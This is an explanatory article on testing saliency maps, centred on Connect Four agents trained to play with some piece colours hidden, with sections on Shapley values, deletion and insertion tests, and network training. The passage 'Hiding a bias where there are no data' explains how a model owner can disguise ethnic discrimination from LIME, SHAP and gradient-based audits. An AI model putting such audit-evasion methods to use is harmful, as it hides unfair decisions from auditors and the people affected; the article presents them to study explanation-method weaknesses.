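# Testing saliency methods with game-playing agents trained on partly hidden boards

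## What is a saliency map, and what would make one correct?

A saliency map, or attribution, is a set of scores for how much each feature of an input mattered to one decision of a neural network. For a photograph, the features are pixels, and software usually draws the scores as a heatmap over the picture. For a position in a board game, the features can be the pieces. Researchers want these scores because a network computes its output from a great many learned numbers, and nobody can read its reasons from those numbers. A map can expose a network that gets right answers for bad reasons. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) recall a case in which saliency methods helped trace an image classifier's success to a watermark.

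A map can also be wrong, and for most networks there is no known correct map to check it against. The many methods for producing maps often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that both explanations rank the features identically, and 0 that the rankings are unrelated. *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta, 2022) proposes comparing the methods through games of Connect Four. What these games can measure depends on how the maps are produced and what counts as a correct map.

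### A move to explain

Connect Four is a two-player game played on an upright board of six rows and seven columns. Players take turns dropping a piece of their own colour into a column, where it falls to the lowest free cell. The first player to line up four of their own pieces horizontally, vertically or diagonally wins, and the game is a draw if the board fills up without such a line. A player has at most seven moves to choose from on each turn, and a game lasts between 7 and 42 turns.

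A program can learn the game by reinforcement learning, that is, by acting and collecting rewards. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines a policy as a function that maps each state of the environment to an action, or to a probability for each action. A value function estimates the total reward the agent can expect from a state if it keeps to its policy. Neural networks that compute these functions are called policy networks and value networks. Wäldchen and colleagues use a single network that outputs both a probability for each of the seven columns and a number between −1 (a sure loss) and 1 (a sure win). The agent trains by self-play, playing both sides and adjusting the network according to how the games end.

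In one position from the experiments, the agent dropped a piece into the second column, which blocked a line its opponent could have completed. A saliency map of this move gives each piece on the board a score. Someone who knows the game would expect the opponent's pieces in the threatened line to get some of the highest scores.

### How the methods arrive at a score

The methods discussed here explain a trained network's decisions one at a time, without changing the network. Wäldchen and colleagues sort them into three families.

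One family of saliency methods approximates the network near the given input with a linear function. A gradient map takes the derivative of the output with respect to each feature, so a feature scores high if a tiny change to it would move the output a lot. SmoothGrad averages that gradient over many randomly perturbed copies of the input. LIME runs the network on samples around the input and fits a linear model to the results.

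Methods based on backpropagation rules pass a score back from the output to the input, layer by layer. The ordinary gradient is computed in the same way, but these methods replace the chain rule with their own rules. Guided Backpropagation follows the gradient but discards negative values at each rectified unit (a unit that outputs zero when its input is negative). Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides each unit's score among the units that feed it, roughly in proportion to their contributions. DeepTaylor derives its rules for this division from a linear approximation of each unit. DeepShap compares each unit's activity with its activity on reference inputs, and divides the difference to approximate the Shapley values defined below. All of these methods are fast because they need only one or a few passes through the network.

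Methods that evaluate partial input compute what the network would output if only some of the features were available, and repeat this for many subsets of features. Some then search for a small subset that preserves the decision, and others average the effect of adding a feature to many different subsets. Both kinds must define what it means for a feature to be absent.

Most of these methods are defined only by the procedure that computes them. Wäldchen and colleagues object that the procedure doesn't guarantee any useful property of the result, so practical trials are the only way to judge it. Haufe and colleagues consider this circular because LIME's inventors never defined which features it should highlight, so the algorithm itself defines importance and cannot fail by that definition.

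### Faithful, sufficient, useful

Saliency maps are usually judged by their faithfulness to the network. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, says an explanation should identify all image regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. But "influence" is ambiguous, as an example from Haufe and colleagues shows. Suppose a model has to recover a quantity Y from two features, where X₂ is noise unrelated to Y and X₁ equals Y − X₂. The best linear model adds the two and gets Y exactly. It needs X₂ to cancel the noise in X₁, yet X₂ on its own carries no information about Y. A map that scores X₂ highly is right about the model's arithmetic, but it misleads anyone who reads it as a list of evidence for Y.

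The same choice comes up in Connect Four, where a map can highlight either the pieces that the agent's computation uses or the pieces that make the move a good one. For a strong agent, these may be mostly the same pieces. If a weak agent chooses moves for bad reasons, a faithful map should show those reasons.

Sufficiency is a different standard, which requires that the highlighted features, shown alone, be enough to produce the same decision. Wäldchen and colleagues tested this on the blocking move described above. They showed the agent the colours of only the half of the pieces that a given map ranked highest, then let it choose again. With most maps, it still blocked. With the LRP map, it moved elsewhere and allowed the opponent to win, as it did when the pieces were ranked by random scores. This example illustrates the test, but a single position is weak evidence against LRP.

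A saliency map can be sufficient without being faithful. In Connect Four, a single move sometimes completes two lines of four at once. The three pieces already in either line may be enough to make the agent play the winning move, in which case a map that marks only one line is sufficient. If the network responds to both lines, that map is not faithful, because it leaves out the other line, which also influenced the output.

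A map can meet both standards and still not help the person who looks at it. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how the correctness of an explanation affects understanding in 200 people. Each participant saw curves with a highlighted stretch and had to predict which of two classes a simulated AI would assign. The researchers had built the curves, so they knew which stretch decided the class and could make the highlight cover 100, 85, 70 or 55% of it. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, the four groups predicted correctly in 69, 62.5, 54.4 and 52.5% of the test rounds, where guessing gives 50%. Predictions were clearly worse at 70% correctness than at 100%. The comparison between 100 and 85% was inconclusive, and below 70% further errors in the highlight made no meaningful difference, presumably because predictions were already close to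 chance. Even with perfect highlights, many participants stayed near chance, and only 14 of 51 could name the pattern that decided the class. These were short online sessions with curves, so the exact percentages will not carry over to other settings, but the results give reason to doubt that every gain in correctness helps the user.

Sarpong and Commey think it is usually ill-posed to ask which saliency map is correct, because each method rests on its own mathematical assumptions, and asking which method is right amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers. Haufe and colleagues also accept several notions of correctness, but they think anyone who offers a method should first say what question it answers, define a correct answer formally, and then test the method on cases where that answer is known. Their position is more useful for building a test. It also means that a test score measures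 only one notion of correctness, and a method may do well by that notion and badly by another.

### Tests with people and tests without

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) introduced the field's standard terms for such tests. Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with the people who would use them in their real work, such as doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation also involves people but gives them a simpler task. One of the paper's examples is predicting a model's output from an explanation, as in the study with the curves. Functionally grounded evaluation uses a proxy task instead of people, and success on that task is meant to track the quality of the explanation. Wäldchen and colleagues group the two kinds that involve people as "human-based" evaluation and contrast them with the functionally grounded kind.

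The obvious argument for a proxy is that experiments on people take time, money and often the approval of an ethics board, while a computer can run thousands of trials overnight. Wäldchen and colleagues add a better argument. When a map looks odd to a person, human judgement cannot determine whether the saliency method is at fault or the map accurately shows that the network reasons in an odd way. A test that measures which information is useful to the network does not depend on human expectations.

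The risk is that a proxy tracks something other than what it stands in for. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered proxies most appropriate where experiments with people had already validated the kind of explanation at issue, though they also allowed them for methods that are not yet mature. They listed matching proxies to applications as an open problem. Nine years later, the evidence is still poor. Baer and colleagues review an earlier study that found no clear link, across several image tasks, between correctness metrics and how well people predicted the model. That study compared whole methods, whose maps also differ in look and complexity, so it cannot isolate correctness as the cause. Haufe and colleagues also point out that the available metrics rank methods inconsistently, so a developer can abuse them by picking the one that favors their own method.

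### Characteristic functions and Shapley values

Sufficiency and credit can both be defined exactly with a characteristic function ν, which assigns a number ν(S) to every subset S of the set of features D = {1, …, d}. The term comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how groups should share what they earn together. There, the members of D are players, and ν(S) is the payoff that the coalition S can secure by itself. For a Connect Four agent, the features are the colours of the d pieces on the board, and ν(S) can be the probability that the policy network gives to its chosen move when only the colours in S are visible.

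The smallest S with ν(S) = ν(D) is what Wäldchen and colleagues call a prime implicant explanation, and it is sufficiency in its purest form. The Shapley value answers a different question, namely how much credit each single feature deserves. Reveal the features one after another in some order, and note how much ν changes at the moment when feature i appears. The average of this change over all possible orders is the Shapley value of i:

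$$\phi_i(\nu)=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\bigl(\nu(S\cup\{i\})-\nu(S)\bigr)$$

The sum runs over every set S that could already be visible when i arrives. The binomial coefficient counts the sets of that size, so all sizes from 0 to d − 1 carry the same total weight, and the factor 1/d makes the weights add up to one. (The preprint of Wäldchen and colleagues omits 1/d from this formula in its introduction, which would make every score d times too large; the version with orders in their appendix is correct.)

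Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate Shapley values with a parliament of 100 seats. Parties A and B hold 49 seats each, party C holds 2, and a vote needs a simple majority to pass. No party has a majority alone, but any two do together, so the party that joins second always completes the majority. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so all three have a Shapley value of 1/3, even though C holds only 2 seats.

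Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only way of sharing credit that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores of all features add up to ν(D) − ν(∅), the difference between showing everything and showing nothing.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every subset containing neither of them get the same score.
- Linearity: if one characteristic function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
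- Null player: a feature that never changes the value of any subset gets zero.

The null-player axiom does not follow from the other three, although Beechey and colleagues describe it as a consequence of them. Splitting the total equally among all features satisfies the other three axioms but gives credit to features that do nothing. The null-player axiom is very important for saliency maps because it rules out a map that is the same shade everywhere.

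An idealised Connect Four position illustrates the axioms. Suppose the network plays a winning move with probability 1 if the colours of all three pieces in the line are visible, and with probability 0 otherwise. Every other piece is a null player and scores zero. The three pieces are interchangeable and their scores must sum to 1, so each gets 1/3. Now suppose the move completes two separate lines, and the colours of either line are enough for the network to play it. The formula gives each of the six pieces 1/6, while a prime implicant explanation contains only the three pieces from one line.

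All this requires ν, which an ordinary network does not supply, because a network trained on complete inputs has no defined output for a partial input. Sarpong and Commey list three common substitutes: replacing each missing feature with a fixed reference value, averaging over values drawn without regard to the visible features, and averaging over values that are plausible given the visible features. When features depend on one another, the two kinds of averaging lead to different Shapley values, and the axioms do not help to choose between them. The cruder substitutes also tend to produce off-manifold inputs, which are unlike those in the network's training data.

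Wäldchen and colleagues propose training a network that is a characteristic function from the start. Their network is a Connect Four agent that learns by self-play on boards where the colours of some pieces are hidden at random. Each saliency method then receives the full board and selects which colours the agent may see before it moves. They compare the methods in a tournament, and the better method is the one whose selections win more games.

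## Why is it hard to trust tests that delete parts of the input?

The most widely used tests of saliency maps depend on a network's outputs for partial inputs, but a network trained on complete inputs has no defined output for a partial one. A deletion test removes the features that a map ranks highest and measures how far the network's output falls. If those features matter to the network's output, it should fall quickly. The test needs neither human judges nor a known correct map. But an image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so the tester must fill in the deleted pixels with something, and that choice can affect how well the map scores.

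### Removing pixels in order of rank

Researchers first ran the test on black-and-white images of handwritten digits. A pixel there has only two values, so removing it meant switching it to the other value, and the procedure became known as pixel-flipping. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to colour photographs:

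1. Divide the photograph into squares of 9 × 9 pixels and rank them by their scores in the saliency map.
2. Replace every pixel in the highest-ranked square with a random value.
3. Run the network again and record its score for the class it originally predicted.
4. Continue with the next square until 100 squares, or 15.7% of the picture, are gone.

The result is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

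$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\Bigl\langle\sum_{k=0}^{L}\bigl(f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\bigr)\Bigr\rangle$$

Here x⁽⁰⁾ is the original picture, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the picture after k replacements, f is the network's score for the class, L is the number of replacements, and the angle brackets stand for an average over all pictures. Suppose the score starts at 1 and three replacements take it to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The drops from the starting score are 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, which average 0.5. A worse ranking might take the score to 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1. The final score is the same, but the average drop is only 0.325.

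Samek and colleagues averaged this over 5,040 photographs from each of three collections and compared the maps with a random ranking. LRP scored highest on all three, ahead of gradient maps and an older backpropagation method called deconvolution. All five researchers had helped to invent LRP. They argue that the test does not favour it, because the test does not rely on LRP's rule for dividing up scores.

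An insertion test works in the other direction, starting from a blank or blurred picture and adding the highest-ranked pixels first. A map scores well if the output rises early. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, follow the usual convention of filling gaps with zeros for deletion and with a blurred copy of the picture for insertion. The two tests normally give the network different pixels, since deletion leaves the low-ranked ones and insertion adds the high-ranked ones. But if a deletion test removes the lowest-ranked pixels first and uses the same filler as the insertion test, both go through the same pictures in opposite order. Møller and colleagues show that either score then determines the other.

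Both tests are still common. *Saliency-R1* (2026) uses them to rank saliency methods for a vision-language model, and interprets better scores as a sign that the highlighted regions have a stronger causal effect on the model's responses.

### The same test on Atari agents

*Benchmarking perturbation-based saliency maps for explaining Atari agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022) applied an insertion test to four agents, one for each of the Atari games Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. (Tobias Huber co-wrote this paper; Felix Huber co-wrote the Connect Four paper.) Each agent receives the last four screens, shrunk to 84 × 84 grey pixels, and computes a q-value for every action, which estimates the future reward after taking it.

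An action's q-value depends partly on how good the situation is whatever the agent does next, so it is of little use for explaining why one action is better than another. The researchers therefore scored each map once by the q-value of the chosen action and once by its advantage, which is that q-value minus the average q-value over all actions.

All five saliency methods in the comparison change parts of the screen and record how the output changes. Occlusion Sensitivity covers one small square at a time with a plain colour, and Noise Sensitivity blurs one small circle at a time. RISE applies many random masks and gives a pixel a high score if the output tends to be high when that pixel is visible. LIME, as used here, samples by switching off groups of similar neighbouring pixels. SARFA counts only changes that are specific to the action under study.

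Huber and colleagues left out the deletion test because they considered it too similar to the way the saliency methods compute their maps. They used an insertion test, which began with a fully covered screen and uncovered 84 pixels per step, about 1.2% of the screen. The cover was black in one version and random noise in the other. They tried 4,918 parameter settings to find ones that score well on the insertion test, and then compared the methods on 1,000 states from each game.

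Even after this tuning, no method did well in every version of the test. SARFA was best at explaining the choice of action and Occlusion Sensitivity at explaining the value of the situation, with Breakout as an exception where LIME did well. But both methods needed a test whose filler suited their own. These are the average areas under the insertion curve for Pac-Man, measured by q-value, where higher is better:

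| Map | Test with black cover | Test with noise cover |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity, black squares | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion Sensitivity, grey squares | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Random scores | 0.53 | 0.85 |

The method does far better than random scores with one filler and worse with the other, although the agent is the same. The areas under the curves are also suspiciously large. The researchers scaled each curve so that the complete screen has the value 1. An area near 3 therefore suggests that the agent assigned many partly covered screens much higher values than the complete one, though states with a value close to zero may inflate the average. In some states, the agent even assigned a higher value to a fully covered screen than to the original.

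The difference between the two outputs is easier to explain. The score display in Pac-Man shows how well the game is going but not where to move. None of the SARFA maps the researchers inspected highlighted it, while the other methods often did. A test that measured only q-values would have counted this against SARFA.

Huber and colleagues also ran sanity checks, which need no filler of their own. They replaced the network's learned parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output, and recomputed the saliency map each time. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change a lot. Noise Sensitivity's maps changed little when the researchers randomised the output layer, because the method adds up changes across all actions. When they restricted it to the chosen action, its maps depended much more on that layer. LIME's maps also stayed similar by one of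 three measures, but probably only because the outlines of its pixel groups stayed the same. Sanity checks can expose a method that ignores the network, but they can't determine which of the remaining methods is best.

### Lost information or a strange input

The filler matters because the output can fall for two reasons. The network may have lost information it needed, or it may be responding to an input unlike anything in its training. Real photographs are a tiny part of all possible grids of pixels, and researchers call this part the data manifold. Training shapes the network's behaviour on the manifold but has little influence on its behaviour elsewhere. A photograph with squares of noise in it is off the manifold, so nobody knows what a sensible output would be for almost all the inputs in a deletion test.

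Samek and colleagues came close to identifying this problem in 2015. They found that gradient maps did worse than a random ranking on one collection of photographs. They attributed this to photographs that lay outside the manifold of the classifier's training images, where its gradients are unreliable. The same reasoning applies more strongly to the noise that their own test adds.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* shows how a poor filler can hide the difference between good and bad maps. Its test deletes patches from breast scans in order of rank and averages the classifier's confidence over the whole run, so lower scores are better. When the patches were painted black, with a value outside the range of any real scan, a random ranking scored 0.355 and Grad-CAM, a leading method, scored 0.347. Confidence collapsed almost regardless of which patches were covered. With attention masking,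 which makes the network leave the patches out of its computation, the random ranking scored 0.512 and Grad-CAM scored 0.336.

The authors also stress that the ranking of the methods changes with the filler, but this is less convincing because the two best methods were never more than 0.01 apart and stayed ahead of the rest with every filler. The study also covers only one classifier, which was right in 57% of cases. Still, changing the filler widened the gap between Grad-CAM and chance about twentyfold, and anyone who had tested only with black patches would have concluded that the maps were nearly worthless.

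The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) compares rankings from several deletion-based tests and finds that they usually disagree. It also cites Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd map that outperformed leading methods on existing metrics. The review attributes these problems to the gap between altered inputs and training images, which in its view improved versions of the tests have not closed. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) presents one such version, which uses an inpainting model to fill the missing parts of a picture with plausible content.

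### A bird's head that was not in the picture

A method can take advantage of strange inputs without anyone intending it. Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta (2021), in *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe*, explain their method with a story about two people. Alice has a photograph that a network classifies as a monkey. She can send Bob only a limited number of its pixels, and Bob fills in the rest at random before he runs the network. Alice should send the pixels that best preserve the answer "monkey". The method searches for a mask s, with a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, that minimises the distortion

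$$D(s)=\mathbb{E}_{n}\bigl[(\Phi(x)-\Phi(s\odot x+(1-s)\odot n))^2\bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i s_i\le k$$

Here x is the photograph, n is random noise, Φ is the network's score for the predicted class, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The number k limits how much of the photograph the mask can keep. The Frank-Wolfe algorithm uses the network's gradient to improve the mask step by step without exceeding this limit.

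Macdonald and colleagues compared their masks with LRP, LIME, gradient maps and other methods in a variant of pixel-flipping that keeps the highest-ranked pixels and randomises the others. Their masks did clearly better on both handwritten digits and photographs, partly because the test measures the same distortion that their search minimises. A mask optimised for one value of k did well at that size but less well at others, so the researchers also combined masks of many sizes to get a good ranking overall.

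In a photograph of a bird, Wäldchen and colleagues found that four versions of the search algorithm had each selected pixels that form a new bird's head, absent from the original. This can happen because the noise does not depend on the pixels next to it. If the mask keeps a head-shaped patch of plain black pixels, the noise around the patch makes its outline visible. The network has learned to recognise such outlines, so it gives a high score for "bird". Wäldchen and colleagues call the shape a superstimulus and compare the mechanism to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. The outline of the mask contains the information that preserves the answer, and the pixels inside it could come from any dark part of the photograph.

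A gradient map of the same photograph showed no such head. Yet the optimised masks beat gradient maps, among other methods, in the pixel-flipping test. The test therefore gives better scores to a kind of map that can add false features than to one that added none here. One photograph doesn't show how often the search adds such features. But the example comes from critics who had no motive to discredit the method, because Pokutta co-wrote both papers and Wäldchen had helped develop the approach that the search builds on.

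Anyone who optimises a map for a deletion or insertion score should check for the same effect. Møller and colleagues train a second network to produce maps that maximise the area under the insertion curve. They report high scores on other metrics too, and their maps pass a sanity check with randomised parameters. A drawn-in bird's head would probably also pass that check, because its shape depends closely on what the network has learned.

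### Hiding a bias where there are no data

Someone who wants to mislead an auditor can exploit the same gap by building a second model that gives the same answers as the original on all realistic inputs and different answers everywhere else. Users notice no difference, but a saliency method that depends on unrealistic inputs produces a different map.

A lender whose model rejects applicants because of their ethnic group could hide this from LIME by adding a component that recognises artificial inputs. The model would then use ethnic group for real applicants and a harmless feature for artificial ones. Most of the samples that LIME takes around a real application look artificial, so its map would show the harmless feature. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) used this strategy against LIME and against SHAP, a family of methods that approximate Shapley values. An insertion test would tend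 to confirm the false map, because nearly every partly filled application looks artificial too.

Gradient maps need a subtler change. Suppose that in the lender's data, ethnic group x₁ and a postcode indicator x₂ always have the same value. The original model computes f(x) = x₁. The lender replaces it with

$$g(x)=x_1+c\,(x_1-x_2)$$

The bracket is zero for every real applicant, so the two models agree for any value of c. But the gradient of g is 1 + c for ethnic group and −c for the postcode. With c = −1, the map gives ethnic group a score of zero and the postcode a score of 1, while every decision stays the same. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) manipulated real networks in this way, and Wäldchen and colleagues list similar attacks on LRP, Grad-CAM and methods based on Shapley values. In all of these attacks, the saliency method depends on behaviour that the training data do not determine.

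### Two ways to define a missing feature

One remedy is to define absence so that strange inputs never arise. The standard definition averages the output over values of the missing features that are plausible given the visible ones:

$$\nu(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(y)\mid y_S=x_S\bigr]=\int f(x_S,y_{S^c})\,p(y_{S^c}\mid x_S)\,dy_{S^c}$$

Here Sᶜ contains the missing features, and p is the probability of their values given the visible ones. Filling in the missing features using p would remove the outline of the bird's head, because a patch of black pixels usually has more black around it and the filler would continue the patch.

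Nobody knows p for photographs. Each picture that Macdonald and colleagues used consists of 150,528 numbers, and the definition requires a separate distribution for every set of visible pixels. No collection of photographs contains enough examples that agree exactly on the visible part. An inpainting model can approximate the distribution, but the test then also depends on that model's quality. Oddly, the definition also implies that deleting a bird's head barely affects the network's output if the surroundings are enough to reconstruct the head, even if the network had relied on it.

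Some researchers reject the definition for a more basic reason. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2020), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that a model is a program that accepts any combination of inputs, so one should find out what an input does by changing its value and leaving the others alone, even if the resulting combinations never occur in the world. This is interventional removal, as opposed to the conditional removal defined above. Macdonald and colleagues cite this work to justify their use of random noise, arguing that a filler adapted to the data can obscure a classifier's reasoning.

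The lender's two models show what is at stake. Write x for the value that both features share for one applicant, and μ for its average over all applicants. These are the Shapley values under each kind of removal:

| Removal | Ethnic group | Postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | (1 + c)(x − μ) | −c(x − μ) |
| Conditional | (x − μ)/2 | (x − μ)/2 |

For the original model, where c = 0, interventional removal correctly gives all the credit to ethnic group. Conditional removal gives half of it to postcode, which the model doesn't use, and this is the error that Janzing and colleagues object to. But the lender can set the interventional scores at will by changing c, while the conditional scores stay the same because they depend only on the model's outputs for realistic applicants.

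Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and conditional removal depends on the purpose. They found interventional removal more suitable for a model of credit risk, and conditional removal more suitable for a search for biological causes. This position is sensible, but it does not make the deletion test a sound measure of why a network made one particular decision. The bird's head is true to the model in the sense that the network responds to that outline, but the outline played no part in how the network classified the original photograph, which did not contain it.

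### Retraining after deletion

If the problem is that the network was never trained on inputs with gaps, one can train a network on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) did this in a benchmark called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". In both the training and test images, they replaced the pixels that a saliency method ranked highest with a fixed value, then trained a new network from scratch. If the new network was much less accurate than the old one, the removed pixels had contained useful information. Because the new network had been trained on images with gaps, unfamiliarity alone could not explain a loss of accuracy. Several well-known methods did about as well as a random ranking.

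ROAR is flawed because it tests a retrained network, while the maps explain the original one. In the lender's data, a correct map of the original model highlights only ethnic group. If a tester removes ethnic group and retrains, the new model learns to use the postcode, which has the same value. Accuracy does not fall, so the correct map gets the worst possible score. ROAR measures a property of the data, namely whether the highlighted features contain information that is unavailable elsewhere in the image. The new network may also learn from the shapes of the gaps. Researchers later responded with ROAD, a test that fills the gaps in a way meant to keep the altered images close to the training distribution.

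ROAR trains a new network after each saliency method has chosen what to remove. Wäldchen and colleagues train their agent on partial inputs first, as researchers already do with many image and language models, so the test uses the same network that the saliency maps explain. However, a saliency method that explains this specially trained network well may still fail on an ordinary network that has only received complete inputs.

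## How is an agent trained to play with part of the board hidden?

Wäldchen and colleagues divide each team into a masker, which picks the colours to reveal, and a player, the agent that moves based on what it can see. During training the masker picks at random, so the player practises on many partly hidden boards before the tournament, where saliency methods pick the colours instead.

Board games suit this kind of training better than photographs do. The input is small, and a piece's colour is hard to guess from its neighbours. In a photograph, a network can often reconstruct scattered missing pixels from the ones around them, so hiding pixels at random would remove little information. A random arrangement of pieces can also be a position from a real game if the two colours are balanced, whereas a random grid of pixels is almost never a real photograph.

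### Three grids for one board

The network receives the board as three grids of six rows and seven columns, filled with zeros and ones. One grid marks the red pieces, which belong to the player who moved first, another marks the blue pieces, and the last marks the open cells. To hide a piece's colour, the masker sets its entry to zero in the red and blue grids and leaves the open grid alone. Each cell therefore has one of four codes:

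| Cell | Red grid | Blue grid | Open grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red piece | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue piece | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Piece of hidden colour | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With every colour visible, the open grid is redundant, because a cell is open exactly when the other two grids both have a zero there. Once the masker hides some colours, only the open grid distinguishes a piece of unknown colour from an empty cell. If m is a grid with a 1 for each colour to show and a 0 for each colour to hide, the masked board is

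$$x[m]=\bigl(m\odot x^{\text{red}},\; m\odot x^{\text{blue}},\; x^{\text{open}}\bigr)$$

Suppose that Red has moved three times and Blue twice. Red holds the three leftmost cells of the bottom row, and Blue's pieces lie on top of the first two. It is Blue's turn, and Blue must play the fourth column or Red will complete a line there. The masker hides two colours: that of the red piece at the bottom of the second column, and that of the blue piece in the first column. These are the four leftmost cells of the two lowest rows before and after (all other cells are open):

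| | Red grid | Blue grid | Open grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full board, second row | 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 |
| Full board, bottom row | 1 1 1 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 |
| Masked board, second row | 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 |
| Masked board, bottom row | 1 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 |

The number of pieces on the masked board still reveals something about the hidden colours. According to *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024), a study of perfect play in Othello and Connect Four, the number of pieces in Connect Four determines whose turn it is, because nobody can pass. It also determines how many pieces each side has. With five pieces on the board, three must be red and two blue. The player sees two red pieces and one blue, so one hidden piece is red and the other is blue. If the lower one is red, Red is about to win, and if the upper one is red, there is no threat. Blue should play the fourth column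 in either case, because an unnecessary block does little harm and ignoring a real threat loses the game.

By the same count, a player who reasons perfectly loses no information when the colour of a single piece is hidden. When the colours of ten pieces are hidden, five of each colour, there are 252 ways to assign them, though the rules of the game exclude some. A network may not learn to count this exactly, but the number of hidden colours is only a rough measure of how much information the player has lost.

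When Wäldchen and colleagues hide a Connect Four piece, they hide only its colour, so the player can still see which cells are occupied. A column is playable if its top cell is open, so the player always knows which moves are legal and only has to judge whether a move is good. If whole pieces were hidden, a full column might look as if it had room, and the player could lose by choosing it. A visible piece above an apparently empty cell would also reveal the hidden piece supporting it. The approach needs a game in which the occupied cells are enough to find a legal move. Wäldchen and colleagues count Go and Hex among such games but not chess or checkers, where the legal moves depend on the colour and type of each piece.

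### How many colours to hide

On each turn of a training game, the program draws a number p uniformly between 0 and a fixed maximum. If the board has t pieces, the program picks p·t of them at random, rounding down, and hides their colours. Wäldchen and colleagues trained three agents with different maximums. FI (full information) always sees every colour, PI-50 (partial information) has a maximum of 0.5, and PI-100 has a maximum of 1.

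In the position with five pieces, PI-50 would see the complete board if p were below 0.2 (a 40% chance), miss one colour if p were between 0.2 and 0.4 (40%), and miss two if p were higher (20%). With 20 pieces on the board, it would miss from zero to nine colours, with each number equally likely. If each colour were instead hidden independently with a probability of one quarter, the number would vary much less, and about four boards in five would have between three and seven hidden colours.

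Because of the rounding, PI-50 practically never trains with exactly half the colours hidden when the number of pieces is even, since p would have to be exactly 0.5. In the tournament, the masker reveals half the colours, rounded up, so with 20 pieces it hides ten, one more than the maximum in training. Wäldchen and colleagues say that this limit keeps the agent on-manifold. That is not quite true when the number of pieces is even, although a network that can handle nine hidden colours can probably handle ten.

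A more important difference is how the masker chooses pieces. The training program picks them without regard to colour, so the pattern of gaps gives the player no clue to what is missing. A saliency method chooses pieces based on the full board, so its patterns could contain such clues.

The program draws a new mask on every turn, so a colour that the player saw on one turn may be hidden on the next. The player has no memory of earlier turns. A player that remembered the game could work out every colour, because between two of its turns the board gains only its own piece and one from its opponent, and the open grid shows where both landed. Hiding colours would then be pointless. Without memory, the player's output depends only on the current board and mask, as a characteristic function requires.

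### A network that plays without search

The strongest programs for games like this, such as AlphaZero, combine a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which simulates many continuations of the game before each move. Wäldchen and colleagues did not use search because they wanted to explain the network's own decision. With search, a move would also depend on the simulated positions, so a saliency map of the current board would explain only part of the decision. Search would also be difficult with hidden colours, because a program cannot tell who has won a simulated game without knowing whose pieces are whose.

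They chose proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that had already produced a strong Connect Four network without search in a 2019 master's thesis by João Crespo. Their network extends Crespo's by two layers:

1. Four convolutional layers, each with 512 channels and filters of 3 × 3 cells, scan the board for local patterns. The first two pad the edges with zeros and keep the size at 6 × 7. The next two don't, and shrink it to 4 × 5 and then 2 × 3.
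2. Five fully connected layers process the resulting 3,072 numbers. The first has 1,024 units and the other four have 512 each.
3. A policy head turns the last layer into the move probabilities, and a value head turns it into the estimate of the result.

All layers before the heads use rectified units. The network has about 11.6 million learned parameters, which is a lot for a board with 42 cells. But the game has about 4.5 trillion possible positions, by the count in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026), and hiding colours multiplies the number of inputs the network may receive.

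For each turn of self-play, the program stores the board, the agent's two outputs, the reward and whether the game ended. A win earns 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. An illegal move earns −2 and ends the game. The program stores only the final turn of such a game, so the penalty teaches the agent to avoid the illegal move without discouraging earlier moves.

The agent therefore has to learn which moves are legal, because nothing in the program prevents an illegal one. In the tournament, illegal-move rates ranged from 0 to 6% across the pairings, according to the slides that Wäldchen and colleagues presented at the conference. The player there draws its move at random according to the seven probabilities, so even a small probability on a full column occasionally leads to an illegal move.

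Earlier turns receive the final reward multiplied by a discount factor of 0.75 for each step before the end. The reward for a win is about 0.24 five steps before the end and about 0.06 ten steps before. This steep discount favours quick wins and gives the agent much more to learn from near the end of a game than from the opening.

Every ten games, the program updates the network in four steps, using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.0001. Each step reduces the loss

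$$L=-\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\min\bigl(rA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\bigr)\bigr]+0.5\,L_{\text{value}}-0.01\,H$$

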